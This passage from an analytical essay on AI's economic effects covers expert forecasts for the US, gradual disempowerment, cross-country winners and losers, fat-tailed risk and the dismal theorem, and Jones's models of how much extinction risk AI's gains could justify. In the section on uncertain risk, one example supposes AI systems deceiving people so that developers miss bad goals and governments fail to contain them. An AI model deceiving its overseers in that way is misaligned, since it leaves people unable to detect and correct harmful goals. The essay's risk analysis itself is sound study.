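The example ignores that payments like these could affect how much people work and invest. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) uses a more realistic model to derive transfers between classes of workers that leave nobody worse off and don't reduce growth. This supports the claim that compensation is possible, but it is little evidence of whether anyone will pay it.

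### Forecasts for the United States

Experts expect a milder outcome than the one in the example. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of AI's effect on the American economy, collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

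Everyone made forecasts for three scenarios, which differ in what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, it can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days. The average economist gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

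The table shows median forecasts for 2050. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. "AI experts" combines the company and policy groups.

| Who answered | GDP growth per year | Labour force participation | Wealth held by the richest 10% of households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest figures in the study | 2.4% | 62.6% | 71.2% |
| Economists, no scenario assumed | 2.5% | 58.3% | 75% |
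| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI experts, rapid scenario | 5.3% | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters, rapid scenario | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| Public, rapid scenario | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

Karger and colleagues attribute to AI about half of the fall in participation under rapid progress, or roughly 10 million jobs. The other half comes mostly from trends such as an ageing population. The changes would be large, but the country has seen similar figures before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, notes that the richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in 1939.

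The economists' forecasts imply that the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under rapid progress than without that assumption ($54.7 trillion compared with $43.7 trillion). The median household's income would be only 7% higher ($100,000 compared with $93,175).

The forecasts for wealth are less encouraging. If total wealth grew in line with GDP, the less wealthy 90% of households would own 20% of a total 25% larger, instead of 25% of the smaller one. These amounts are equal, so the richest tenth would get all of the extra wealth. The superforecasters expected hardly any extra concentration, so on their figures the other 90% would get some of it too.

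Rapid progress would therefore pass the Kaldor-Hicks test on these forecasts and would probably pass the utilitarian one. It would almost certainly fail the Pareto test, because people who lose their jobs can end up worse off even if the median rises. Income may also be a poor guide to welfare. Economists expected income to be higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, but they expected average life satisfaction in 2050 to be slightly lower, at 6.5 out of 10 compared with 6.7.

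These medians deserve only moderate confidence. About 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group the organisers picked for being well known. The economists were also very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their typical 80% range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%, and at the low end tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

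### Disagreement about effects, not speed

Forecasters might disagree because they expect AI to improve at different speeds, or because they expect different effects from the same AI. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that speed was the main reason. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts into parts.

The economists disagreed much more about AI's economic effects than about its pace. For GDP growth in 2030, each economist's own uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the variance. Disagreement about what would happen at a given level of AI accounted for 16%, and disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for 0.3%. For participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounted for 40% and disagreement about the level of AI for 0.2%.

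The result depends partly on the economists' view that the speed of AI progress matters little. Their median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one, so two economists could disagree completely about which scenario to expect and still give similar forecasts. Disagreement about speed would matter far more among people who expect rapid progress to bring growth of 20% or more. Two economists might also have imagined different AI systems when they read the same description, in which case some of their disagreement about effects was about the AI itself.

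Better evidence about the speed of AI progress probably won't settle who gains from it. Economists who accept that very capable AI is coming still disagree about how quickly companies will adopt it, whether new jobs will replace the old ones and how governments will respond.

### When nobody needs the losers

Hicks's hope that the losers will gain later assumes they can still earn a living or demand a share. British workers eventually could, partly because factories needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, both from January 2025, argue that AI could take this power away.

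Capital is distributed much more unequally than the capacity to work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that inequality will therefore rise by default if AI replaces human labour, since ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital.

Labour receives about 55% of American output. If wages are spread evenly and the richest tenth, who own 71% of the wealth, receive 71% of the rest, then by a rough calculation the other 90% get about 63% of all income. If AI did all the work and the richest tenth owned 80% of everything, the others would get 20%. The economy would have to more than triple for them to have as much income as before. Wages aren't spread evenly, so this overstates the fall, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

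Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, are more concerned with power than with income. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People can vote and choose what to buy, and the economy and the state both depend on human work. AI could weaken both kinds of influence, roughly as follows:

1. Companies replace workers with AI to cut costs, and those that insist on close human oversight fall behind.
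2. Less money goes to wages, so companies have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.
3. Strikes lose their force because employers can manage without the strikers.
4. Governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on wages, which gives them less reason to care what citizens think.
5. The companies that profit use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier changes harder to reverse.

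None of this requires an AI that seeks power or a person who plans the outcome. People could also lose skills they might have used to resist that outcome. If a student expects AI to be better at programming by the time she graduates, she has less reason to learn to program, and companies then have even more reason to use AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or become richer, but they have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If we apply the four rules only to income, relative disempowerment can look like an improvement, even though people have lost the means to protect that income.

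*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to the paper, highlights its point that, until now, any culture that lasted had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. If AI does the work, harmful ideas could spread without that limit.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) worries more about the people who own AI. He argues that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because strikes and riots threatened their safety and their factories. Owners of robots would have much less to fear from a strike, and they might also have better ways to prevent unrest. He cites research which found that local governments in China responded to protests by buying AI facial recognition, and that this reduced unrest.

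Money for compensation could also disappear, because income tax receipts would fall just as more people needed support. Carvalho imagines a rich family converting its car factory to make robots, which then clean the family's house and grow its food. The family no longer pays wages or sells anything, so the government has far fewer transactions to tax.

Carvalho presents this as a worst case without claiming it is likely. The argument also has a gap, because even if rich families no longer need anyone else, other people can still farm, teach and build houses for each other, as they do now. They become destitute only if they also lose access to land, energy or materials. Competition from AI could make these unaffordable by driving up their prices, but anyone who owned land would profit from the rise. The danger is therefore greatest for people who have only their labour to sell.

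He argues that nobody would choose such a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", before knowing whether they would belong to the elite. That seems right for his worst case, but people behind the veil could still accept some unequal outcomes. In the earlier example, someone who valued income by its logarithm and had an equal chance of being any of the 100 people would accept AI if the ninety lost 20%, but refuse it if the ninety lost 25%.

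### Ownership, taxes and votes

The obvious reply is that people can use their existing political power to share the gains. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal treatment of AI agents, points out that someone must receive the returns from automation, and that governments can direct some of them to people who lose their jobs. People will also still be able to vote and regulate AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds stronger competition policy, taxes on capital, training and collective bargaining to the options.

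Collective bargaining and training are the least convincing of these remedies if AI can do nearly every job, because both, unlike taxes and votes, work only when employers need people.

Retired people are good evidence for the reply. They can't threaten to strike, but they do vote. Carvalho himself reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and that rising Social Security benefits can explain the whole improvement. The comparison isn't perfect, since workers' taxes paid for those benefits and most workers expect to be old one day, whereas owners of AI may not expect to need a basic income. But if AI made most people poorer, the losers would be a majority of voters, which pensioners have never been.

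Countries that depend on oil are a less comforting comparison, because their governments also get much of their money without relying on citizens' work. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Saudi Arabia's monarchy has shared some of its oil wealth with citizens but has never let them vote it out of power, which looks a lot like relative disempowerment. Voters may be able to secure a share of AI's profits if their institutions are strong before the money arrives.

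Compensation would probably be affordable. One policy in the survey by Karger and colleagues, a basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult, would cost a little over $3 trillion a year at today's population. The economists' forecasts imply that rapid progress would add about $11 trillion to the economy in 2050, so the payments would take roughly 30% of the extra output.

Whether governments would pay is much less certain. About 37% of economists and 48% of the public supported the basic income, while 14% of economists and 57% of the public supported a job guarantee. The median economist gave either policy less than a 1% chance of being implemented by the end of 2026. That deadline was very short, though, and many respondents thought rapid AI progress would eventually make such policies more likely.

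Ownership could spread the gains without relying on yearly decisions about taxes. Someone with shares doesn't need a job to benefit from AI, and if AI systems serve their owners well, even small savers could get excellent investment advice. But many people own almost nothing, and the law often keeps ordinary savers from investing in private companies. Ownership also depends on a government that protects it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on shares has no other income if a government seizes them.

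In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubted that people who no longer produced anything would keep real control of their property. He compared them to kings who once owned everything and became figureheads. The comparison is imperfect, because several kings lost their power through wars and revolutions rather than quietly and gradually. Duvenaud also accepted that keeping people alive might be very cheap. If the economy grew to 100 times its present size and the population stayed the same, giving everyone today's average income would take 1% of output.

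That is the best reason to expect people to remain comfortable even if they lose their bargaining power. A few generous owners, or one old law that nobody bothers to repeal, might be enough. But people who depend on generosity have no good way to respond if it stops.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment and notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption could be wrong, because people losing their jobs might vote for governments that slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that companies could use their wealth to prevent this, and that a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Nobody has enough evidence to say which pressure would be stronger.

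The timing of compensation matters more here than in the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. If people's bargaining power is shrinking, a promise to share the gains in twenty years is worth much less than a tax or a public shareholding that exists now. Carvalho wants governments to act before the winners are organised. He suggests using competition policy to limit economic control as well as protect consumers, and choosing some legislators by lot, since nobody can buy influence over a candidate before the draw.

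### Winners and losers among countries

Voters can tax those who gain from AI only if their government can collect the tax. Carvalho expects American and Chinese companies to dominate AI if advanced systems remain expensive to build. Other governments might struggle to tax them, because a company can put its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its own foreign branches to use it. A country that relied on American AI for much of its work would also be vulnerable to a cutoff by the supplier, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

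Many countries grew richer by using cheap labour to make goods for export, but AI could make that labour much less valuable. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning by economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI might reverse this kind of development. It adds that poorer countries may face less automation at first but also lack much of the infrastructure they need to benefit from AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the most advanced AI could also centralise political power and control over knowledge, widening the gap between rich and poor countries.

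Small losses in poor countries could outweigh large gains in a rich one. Suppose AI made all 340 million Americans 25% richer and three billion people in poorer countries 2.5% poorer. If we measure welfare by the sum of the logarithms of everyone's incomes, the gains and losses would cancel out. But if those three billion people had an average income of $2,000, they would lose only $150 billion a year, less than 2% of the roughly $11 trillion Americans would gain.

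Compensation between countries could cost even less than compensation within one, but it is also less likely to happen. A laid-off office worker in Ohio can vote for someone who promises to tax AI companies, but a garment worker in Bangladesh can't vote in American elections. Rich countries give well under 1% of their national income in foreign aid. An American government could sincerely judge AI a great success for its own citizens even as total welfare worldwide fell.

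These losses aren't inevitable. Poor countries could gain a great deal from cheap medical advice or teaching, and their gains would count heavily under any rule that favours the worse off. Carvalho thinks cheap AI that anyone can run would greatly reduce the power of the leading companies, and he took the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 as a sign that this had become more likely. Every country could then have its own systems. But cheap AI would also make it easier to replace workers everywhere, so it would do more to protect a country from foreign companies than to preserve its workers' bargaining power.

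## What fat tails do to averages and to confidence

Anyone who adds up AI's possible gains and losses has to decide how to treat the least likely ones, because a few of these can outweigh everything else. In the invented gamble B, a 1% chance of an outcome worth +200 made the average positive. Some distributions are harder to handle because they have no average.

### Averages that never settle

The standard example of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an outcome exceeds x is x^(−a), for any x of at least 1. A smaller *a* means a fatter tail. If *a* is greater than 1, the average outcome is a/(a − 1), which is 2 when *a* is 2 and 11 when *a* is 1.1. If *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

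Suppose *a* is 1/2. An outcome then has a 10% chance of exceeding 100, a 1% chance of exceeding 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of exceeding a million. Each time the size grows a hundredfold, the probability falls only tenfold. Rarer outcomes therefore add more to the average than common ones do, and the average keeps growing as we include more of them.

We can make the average finite by choosing a cap, *c*, and counting every larger outcome as *c*. The average is then 1 plus the area under the curve x^(−1/2) between 1 and *c*, or 2√c − 1. A cap of 100 gives an average of 19, and a cap of 10,000 gives 199.

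Suppose AI has a 90% chance of bringing a gain and a 10% chance of bringing a loss, and the size of each follows this distribution. If we don't cap the sizes, the average is an infinite gain minus an infinite loss, which is undefined. Capping them gives a defined average, but its sign depends on where we set the caps.

| Cap on gains | Cap on losses | Average outcome | Median outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
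| 100 | 100 | +15.2 | +3.24 |
| 100 | 10,000 | −2.8 | +3.24 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | +159.2 | +3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | −20.8 | +3.24 |

The first average is 0.9 × 19 − 0.1 × 19 = 15.2. Raising only the cap on losses lowers it to 0.9 × 19 − 0.1 × 199 = −2.8, and it turns negative when the cap reaches about 7,400. The two calculations differ only in losses greater than 100, which have a total probability of 1%. The median is the same in every row.

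Finite averages can be almost as fragile. Suppose *a* is 2 for gains and 1.1 for losses, with the same 90% and 10% chances. The average outcome is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 11 = +0.7. If *a* is instead 1.05 for losses, the average loss rises from 11 to 21 and the average outcome falls to −0.3. To tell these cases apart, someone would need to know whether 0.63% or 0.79% of losses exceed 100.

Evidence about moderate outcomes is little help in estimating the chance of extreme ones. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compared a fat-tailed Pareto distribution for global warming by the end of the century with an exponential one, which has a thin tail because each extra degree cuts the probability by the same proportion. He set both to give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The chance of warming above 10°C was 4.1% with the fat tail and 0.67% with the thin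 one. For 20°C, the figures were 1.7% and 0.0045%, a difference of nearly 400 times. He knew of no data that could show which distribution was right.

### The dismal theorem

The best-known argument about fat tails and policy also comes from climate economics. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem. It concerns how much people today should give up to provide one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in an uncertain future. Under his assumptions, there is no limit to that amount. The argument has four steps:

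1. On a common assumption about risk aversion, the value of an extra unit of consumption quadruples each time consumption halves, so it grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
2. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. People have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations, and they have no firm reason to rule out a very large one.
3. This uncertainty fattens the tail. A bell curve with a known spread has a thin tail, but an average over many bell curves, some of them very wide, has a fat one.
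4. As we consider worse and worse collapses, the value of an extra unit rises faster than the probability falls. The average value of that unit is therefore infinite.

More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them removes the infinity, because rare disasters almost never appear in the data. Weitzman concluded that we should take extreme risks more seriously because estimates of them are vague and speculative, which many economists had treated as a reason to leave them out.

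He didn't think society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. To get a finite answer, he set a lowest possible level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. If they value avoiding it at 1,000 times their current consumption, they should give up about 83% of that consumption to remove a 0.5% risk. If they value it at 100 times, which is close to common estimates for a single person's life, his formula gives 33%. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much people value avoiding the catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure.

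Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. This matters for judging the replies, many of which are about the details.

### How other economists replied

The economist William Nordhaus thought the theorem led to absurd conclusions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay however small the chance of an impact, even if far below one in a trillion trillion. He prefers to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

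He also showed that a fat tail alone isn't enough to produce the infinity. In his simplified version, people's risk aversion, measured on a standard scale, has to exceed the tail's exponent (the *a* of the Pareto distribution) by at least 1. He estimated that exponent at about 2.3 to 4.5, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and a second set of economic disasters. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show. Weitzman's own examples use a risk aversion of 2.

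This is good evidence about wars and depressions but weak evidence about extinction, because countries that collapsed could still import food and receive aid from the rest of the world.

Nordhaus's third objection is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If nothing people do could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes are the same under every policy and shouldn't affect which policy people choose. The published version of his paper, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), finds no universal rule for when to apply cost-benefit analysis.

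Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed these and other criticisms and accepted only those about the value of consumption near zero. He rejected the claim that including policies in the analysis defeats the theorem, because that claim usually assumes people can pass wealth to the future with certainty. If a catastrophe could destroy that wealth, the infinity can return. He also noted that the theorem's main lesson doesn't require a fat tail. If people are moderately risk averse and zero consumption is infinitely bad, any chance of it makes expected welfare infinitely negative.

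The dispute is therefore mostly about how bad the worst outcome is, as Pindyck's two distributions show. In his model, the average value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 times today's with the thin tail and infinite with the fat one. If this value instead stops rising once warming reaches 10°C, by which point people have lost 91% of their consumption, his formulas give 12.6 for the thin tail and 12.8 for the fat one. If it stops rising at 6°C, the thin tail gives the higher figure, 11.2 compared with 9.0, because the thin-tailed distribution makes moderately bad outcomes more likely. So a fat tail doesn't always justify more caution than a thin one.

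### Do AI's possible outcomes fit?

Weitzman's theorem concerns a world where people become poorer and poorer but go on living, whereas extinction leaves nobody alive. Millner favours measuring total welfare as the number of people multiplied by the gap between their average welfare and a fixed "critical level", the welfare at which an additional person makes the world neither better nor worse. By this measure, total welfare is zero when nobody is alive, so the loss from extinction is whatever the future would otherwise have been worth. That loss is finite if the future is finite.

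But finite losses can be enormous. If only people alive today count, the loss is about 8 billion lives. If everyone who might ever live counts, it could be 10⁵² lives, an estimate that Bentham's Bulldog cites. These figures differ by a factor of more than 10⁴², and the difference comes from ethics and assumptions about space settlement, not from evidence about AI. Weitzman warned that putting an arbitrary bound on losses only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the bound. The losses could be larger still for someone who thinks some futures full of suffering would be worse than extinction.

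Whether the gains have a limit depends on many of the same judgements. By Bostrom's figures, people alive today could gain at most about 1,360 extra years of life each. If value keeps growing with resources, the upper tail includes futures in which humanity uses the resources of every galaxy it could reach.

It would be inconsistent to count all future people when calculating the loss from extinction but only today's patients when calculating the benefits of AI. A pessimist could still argue that the potential loss is much larger, because if humanity would eventually settle the galaxies without advanced AI, then AI adds little to that future and puts all of it at risk. An optimist could reply that without AI, humanity would probably never get there, or would destroy itself first. The comparison therefore depends on what would happen without AI, which we can't infer from the size of the universe.

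Whether AI's outcomes have a fat tail also depends on how the term is defined. In the loose sense, a distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes contribute much or most of the average. Climate change seems to qualify. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) attributes around half or more of the expected loss to outcomes in the "extremely unlikely" range of 0–5%. AI also qualifies for anyone who thinks it resembles the invented gamble A, in which a 5% chance of disaster outweighed everything else.

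In the strict sense, whether a tail is fat depends on how quickly probability falls as outcomes get larger. Weitzman counts any tail that falls more slowly than an exponential one, while Conte and Kelly (2021) reserve the word "fat" for tails that fall as slowly as a Pareto distribution's. Nobody has shown that AI's outcomes have such a tail. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen dangers that might be comparable to catastrophic climate change, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement", but neither estimated how likely outcomes of different sizes were.

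It's hard to see how anyone could do so now. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with new medicines. Doctors who worry that a drug will damage the liver already know what liver damage looks like and roughly how serious it is, so they mainly need to find out how often it happens. For AI, even the list of possible harms is incomplete. Their simplest model of losses uses a thin-tailed exponential distribution. Another modeller could choose a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show who was right.

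So a fat tail in the strict sense is an assumption about AI, while one in the loose sense follows from two judgements that many people share, that extreme outcomes have at least a few per cent of the probability and that they matter far more than ordinary ones. A fat tail in the loose sense is enough to make it hard to tell whether the average is positive or negative, but it doesn't make the average undefined, as two infinite tails would.

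### Uncertainty about the risk itself

The calculations so far used a single probability of loss, but estimates of the risk from AI differ by factors of hundreds. Suppose four equally credible forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 60%. The ordinary average (arithmetic mean) of these estimates is 17.8%, while the geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 2.8%.

For a single decision about whether to take the risk, the right figure is usually the arithmetic mean, 17.8%. If each forecaster is right in 250 of 1,000 hypothetical worlds, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.25 + 2.5 + 25 + 150, or about 178. The geometric mean would give only 28. About 84% of the catastrophes happen in worlds where the most worried forecaster is right, so the decision depends mainly on how credible that forecaster is.

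The geometric mean describes a typical estimate better than the arithmetic mean when people disagree by factors of ten. It can also be reasonable for combining forecasts if everyone is estimating the same risk and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But very low forecasts have a large effect on it. If the most optimistic forecaster said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, while the geometric mean would fall to about 0.5%. If that forecaster said 0%, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang did about the risk by 2030, the geometric mean would be zero whatever everyone else said.

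Neither average is much use for deciding whether to pay for more research. In the earlier example, AI's expected value at a risk of *p* is 1 − 10*p*. At 17.8% this is −0.78, so not building AI, which scores 0, would be better. But if people could first learn which forecaster was right, they could build AI if the risk was 0.1% or 1% and not build it at 60%, while at 10% both choices would score 0. Before they knew the answer, this plan would be worth (0.99 + 0.90 + 0 + 0)/4, or about +0.47. The research is valuable because the estimates differ so much, and an average doesn't show how much they differ.

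Forecasters also have to combine their uncertainty about the separate steps that lead to a catastrophe. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord faced a similar problem in a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying one best guess for each of several factors. Their paper instead used the wide range of estimates for each factor, and found a substantial chance that humanity is alone even if the average number of civilisations is high.

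The same method works for AI. If a path to catastrophe has five steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, there are 32 possible combinations.

| Steps with a probability of 90% | Combinations | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | 59% |
| Four | 5 | 6.6% |
| Three | 10 | 0.73% |
| Two or fewer | 16 | 0.08% or less |

In 26 of the 32 combinations, the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. One step with a low probability makes the result low, and high probabilities at other steps can't offset it, because no probability is greater than 100%. Someone convinced by this might conclude that we probably live in a low-risk world.

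That conclusion can be correct without making AI a good bet. The average over all 32 combinations is 3.1%, the same as if we gave every step its average probability of 50% and multiplied (0.5⁵). Accounting for the uncertainty therefore doesn't reduce the overall risk, but it does show that most of the risk comes from one combination in which everything goes wrong.

The method also relies heavily on the steps being independent, but some facts could affect several steps at once. If AI systems turn out to be very good at deceiving people, for example, developers are less likely to notice bad goals and governments are less likely to contain the system. If one fact made all five steps either 10% or 90% likely, with equal odds, the average risk would be about 30%, nearly ten times as high as if the steps were independent. Real steps are probably somewhere between these two cases.

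### How confident can either side be?

Fat tails make it hard to be confident that AI's expected value is positive, and just as hard to be confident that it is negative. In the first table, raising the cap on losses made the average negative, and raising the cap on gains made it positive again just as easily. A pessimist who says that no benefit could make up for extinction needs a reason to think that the upper tail is smaller than the lower one.

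Either side could have a good reason for a firm answer. Someone who counts only people alive today has fairly tight limits on both gains and losses, and may be able to defend one. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 90%, or who has good grounds to think it is negligible, may be able to as well. But fat tails rule out reaching a firm answer by looking only at the likely outcomes or at just one of the tails.

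Fat tails have much less effect on the claim that a good outcome is likely. In every row of that table, AI had a 90% chance of bringing a gain, and someone could be confident of this without knowing whether the average was positive or negative. But that confidence needs its own support. If people know too little about AI to say how bad its worst effects would be, they may also know too little to be sure that good effects are nine times as likely as bad ones.

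Even when the average is uncertain, some policies are less uncertain than others. In the example, lowering the cap on losses from 10,000 to 100 raises the average by 18, whatever the cap on gains. A safety measure that makes the worst outcomes less likely and gives up little of the possible gain is worth having, even for people who can't agree on whether to build AI at all. It is harder to judge measures that reduce both tails, such as a long pause that prevents a catastrophe but might also prevent an extremely good future.

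### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Some people reject this way of thinking because it can let a tiny probability of vast value outweigh everything else. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises to use magical powers to create 10⁴⁰ happy lives if you give him your wallet. If you think there is one chance in 10²⁰ that he is honest, the expected benefit is 10²⁰ lives. He can promise more if you hesitate, yet almost everyone thinks you should keep the wallet.

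One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Weitzman objected that we shouldn't treat a probability as exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise. A sensible threshold would also have to be very low, because, as Quiggin points out, most of the dangers people insure against, such as a car crash or death in a given year, have a chance of less than 5%.

Ignoring every risk below a threshold can allow a large total risk, even if the threshold is very low. Suppose a government ignores any risk below one in 100,000, and companies run 100,000 separate experiments that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The government would ignore every experiment, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 9.5%. The government could avoid this by judging all the experiments together, but then its decision would depend on how it grouped them.

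Another response is to put an upper limit on value, so that the stranger's promises eventually stop mattering. The mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that paradoxes of this kind are unavoidable if value has no limit. But a limit can make 4 billion extra lives matter more than 900 billion, which many people would find hard to accept. Suppose a future with N billion happy people has a value of N/(N + 10), which can never exceed 1. Going from 8 billion people to 12 billion then adds about 0.10, while going from 100 billion to a trillion adds only about 0.08.

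The result Millner relies on shows that if there is a limit on how bad outcomes can be, then once we have chosen two policies to compare, sufficiently improbable events can't reverse their ranking. But how improbable they have to be depends on the limit. If the worst outcome scores −1,000,000, a one-in-10,000 chance of it still takes 100 off the average. So Millner goes too far in thinking that even a very large limit stops extremely improbable disasters from affecting the choice between policies.

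None of this is a reason to ignore extinction at the probabilities most AI researchers report, because neither 10% nor 1% is tiny. The objection is much more damaging to arguments that multiply a minute chance by 10⁵² future lives, whether for building AI or for stopping it. It could also make gamble B's average negative. If we ignored every outcome with a probability below 2%, the 1% chance of +200 would no longer count and the average would fall from +1.14 to −0.86.

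In the 2022 forecasts, the median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. If risks below a threshold of 1% were ignored, the experts would still have to count the risk in full, while the superforecasters would treat it as zero.

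## How much risk of catastrophe the gains could justify

Someone who has settled on a probability of catastrophe still has to judge whether AI's benefits are worth the risk. To decide this, economists usually compare what people would pay to avoid dying with what they would gain from being richer or living longer. The highest acceptable risk of extinction ranges from about 2% to 97%, depending on the assumptions.

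### A single gamble

Suppose AI will either make everyone ten times richer or kill everyone. To find the highest acceptable risk, we need to put life and consumption on the same scale. Let extinction be worth 0 and life at today's consumption be worth 6.

The 6 comes from Charles Jones's working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which an academic journal published in 2024. A typical estimate of the value of an American life is $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, this is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000.

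With logarithmic utility, multiplying consumption by ten adds ln 10, or about 2.3, which raises the value of life from 6 to about 8.3. If the risk of extinction is *p*, the gamble is worth (1 − *p*) × 8.3, which is more than 6 as long as *p* is below 1 − 6/8.3, or 27.7%.

On the standard scale, logarithmic utility has a risk aversion of 1, and many economists use higher values. With a risk aversion of 2, life at *c* times today's consumption is worth 7 − 1/*c*. Life is then worth 6 today and 6.9 after a tenfold rise in consumption, so the highest justifiable risk is 1 − 6/6.9, or 13.0%. The value of life can't rise above 7 however much consumption grows, so no gain in consumption justifies a risk above 1 − 6/7, or 14.3%.

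| Rise in consumption | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Thousandfold | 53.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | Anything below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 10%, and their mean was 18.3%. With a risk aversion of 2, a tenfold rise in consumption would justify a 10% risk, but no rise would justify an 18.3% risk.

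These limits are probably too high, because people would also get richer without AI. If consumption would double anyway, refusing the gamble is worth 6.5 instead of 6, and the limit for a tenfold rise falls from 13.0% to 5.8%.

The $10 million figure is also a weak basis for judging such large risks. It describes how people trade money against small risks, such as paying $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death. Someone who makes that trade might not accept a one-in-eight chance of death for any amount of money. With a risk aversion of 2, the formula also implausibly gives a negative value to life on less than about $5,700 a year, although billions of people live on less and clearly want to go on living.

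### How long to run a dangerous technology

In his first model, Jones works out how long people should use an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. He says he made up the yearly risk to illustrate the trade-off.

Another year of AI-driven growth is worth the risk as long as the growth rate exceeds the yearly risk of catastrophe multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, people should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today.

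With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that consumption has to increase 55-fold before it reaches ten. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, consumption only has to rise by 57%, so people would stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, people should stop once a year of life is worth five years of consumption. It is already worth more than that, so they should never start. The answer therefore depends on whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%, which nobody knows.

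In the model, making AI safer per year of use can increase the total risk of catastrophe, because people have a reason to use it for longer. If engineers halved the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, people with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of about 50%. People with a risk aversion of 2 would run it for 11 years, and their total risk would rise from 4.4% to 5.3%.

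### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, people face the whole risk at once when they adopt AI. AI raises annual consumption growth from 2% to 10%. Jones then adds the possibility that AI also halves the 1% annual death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
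|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
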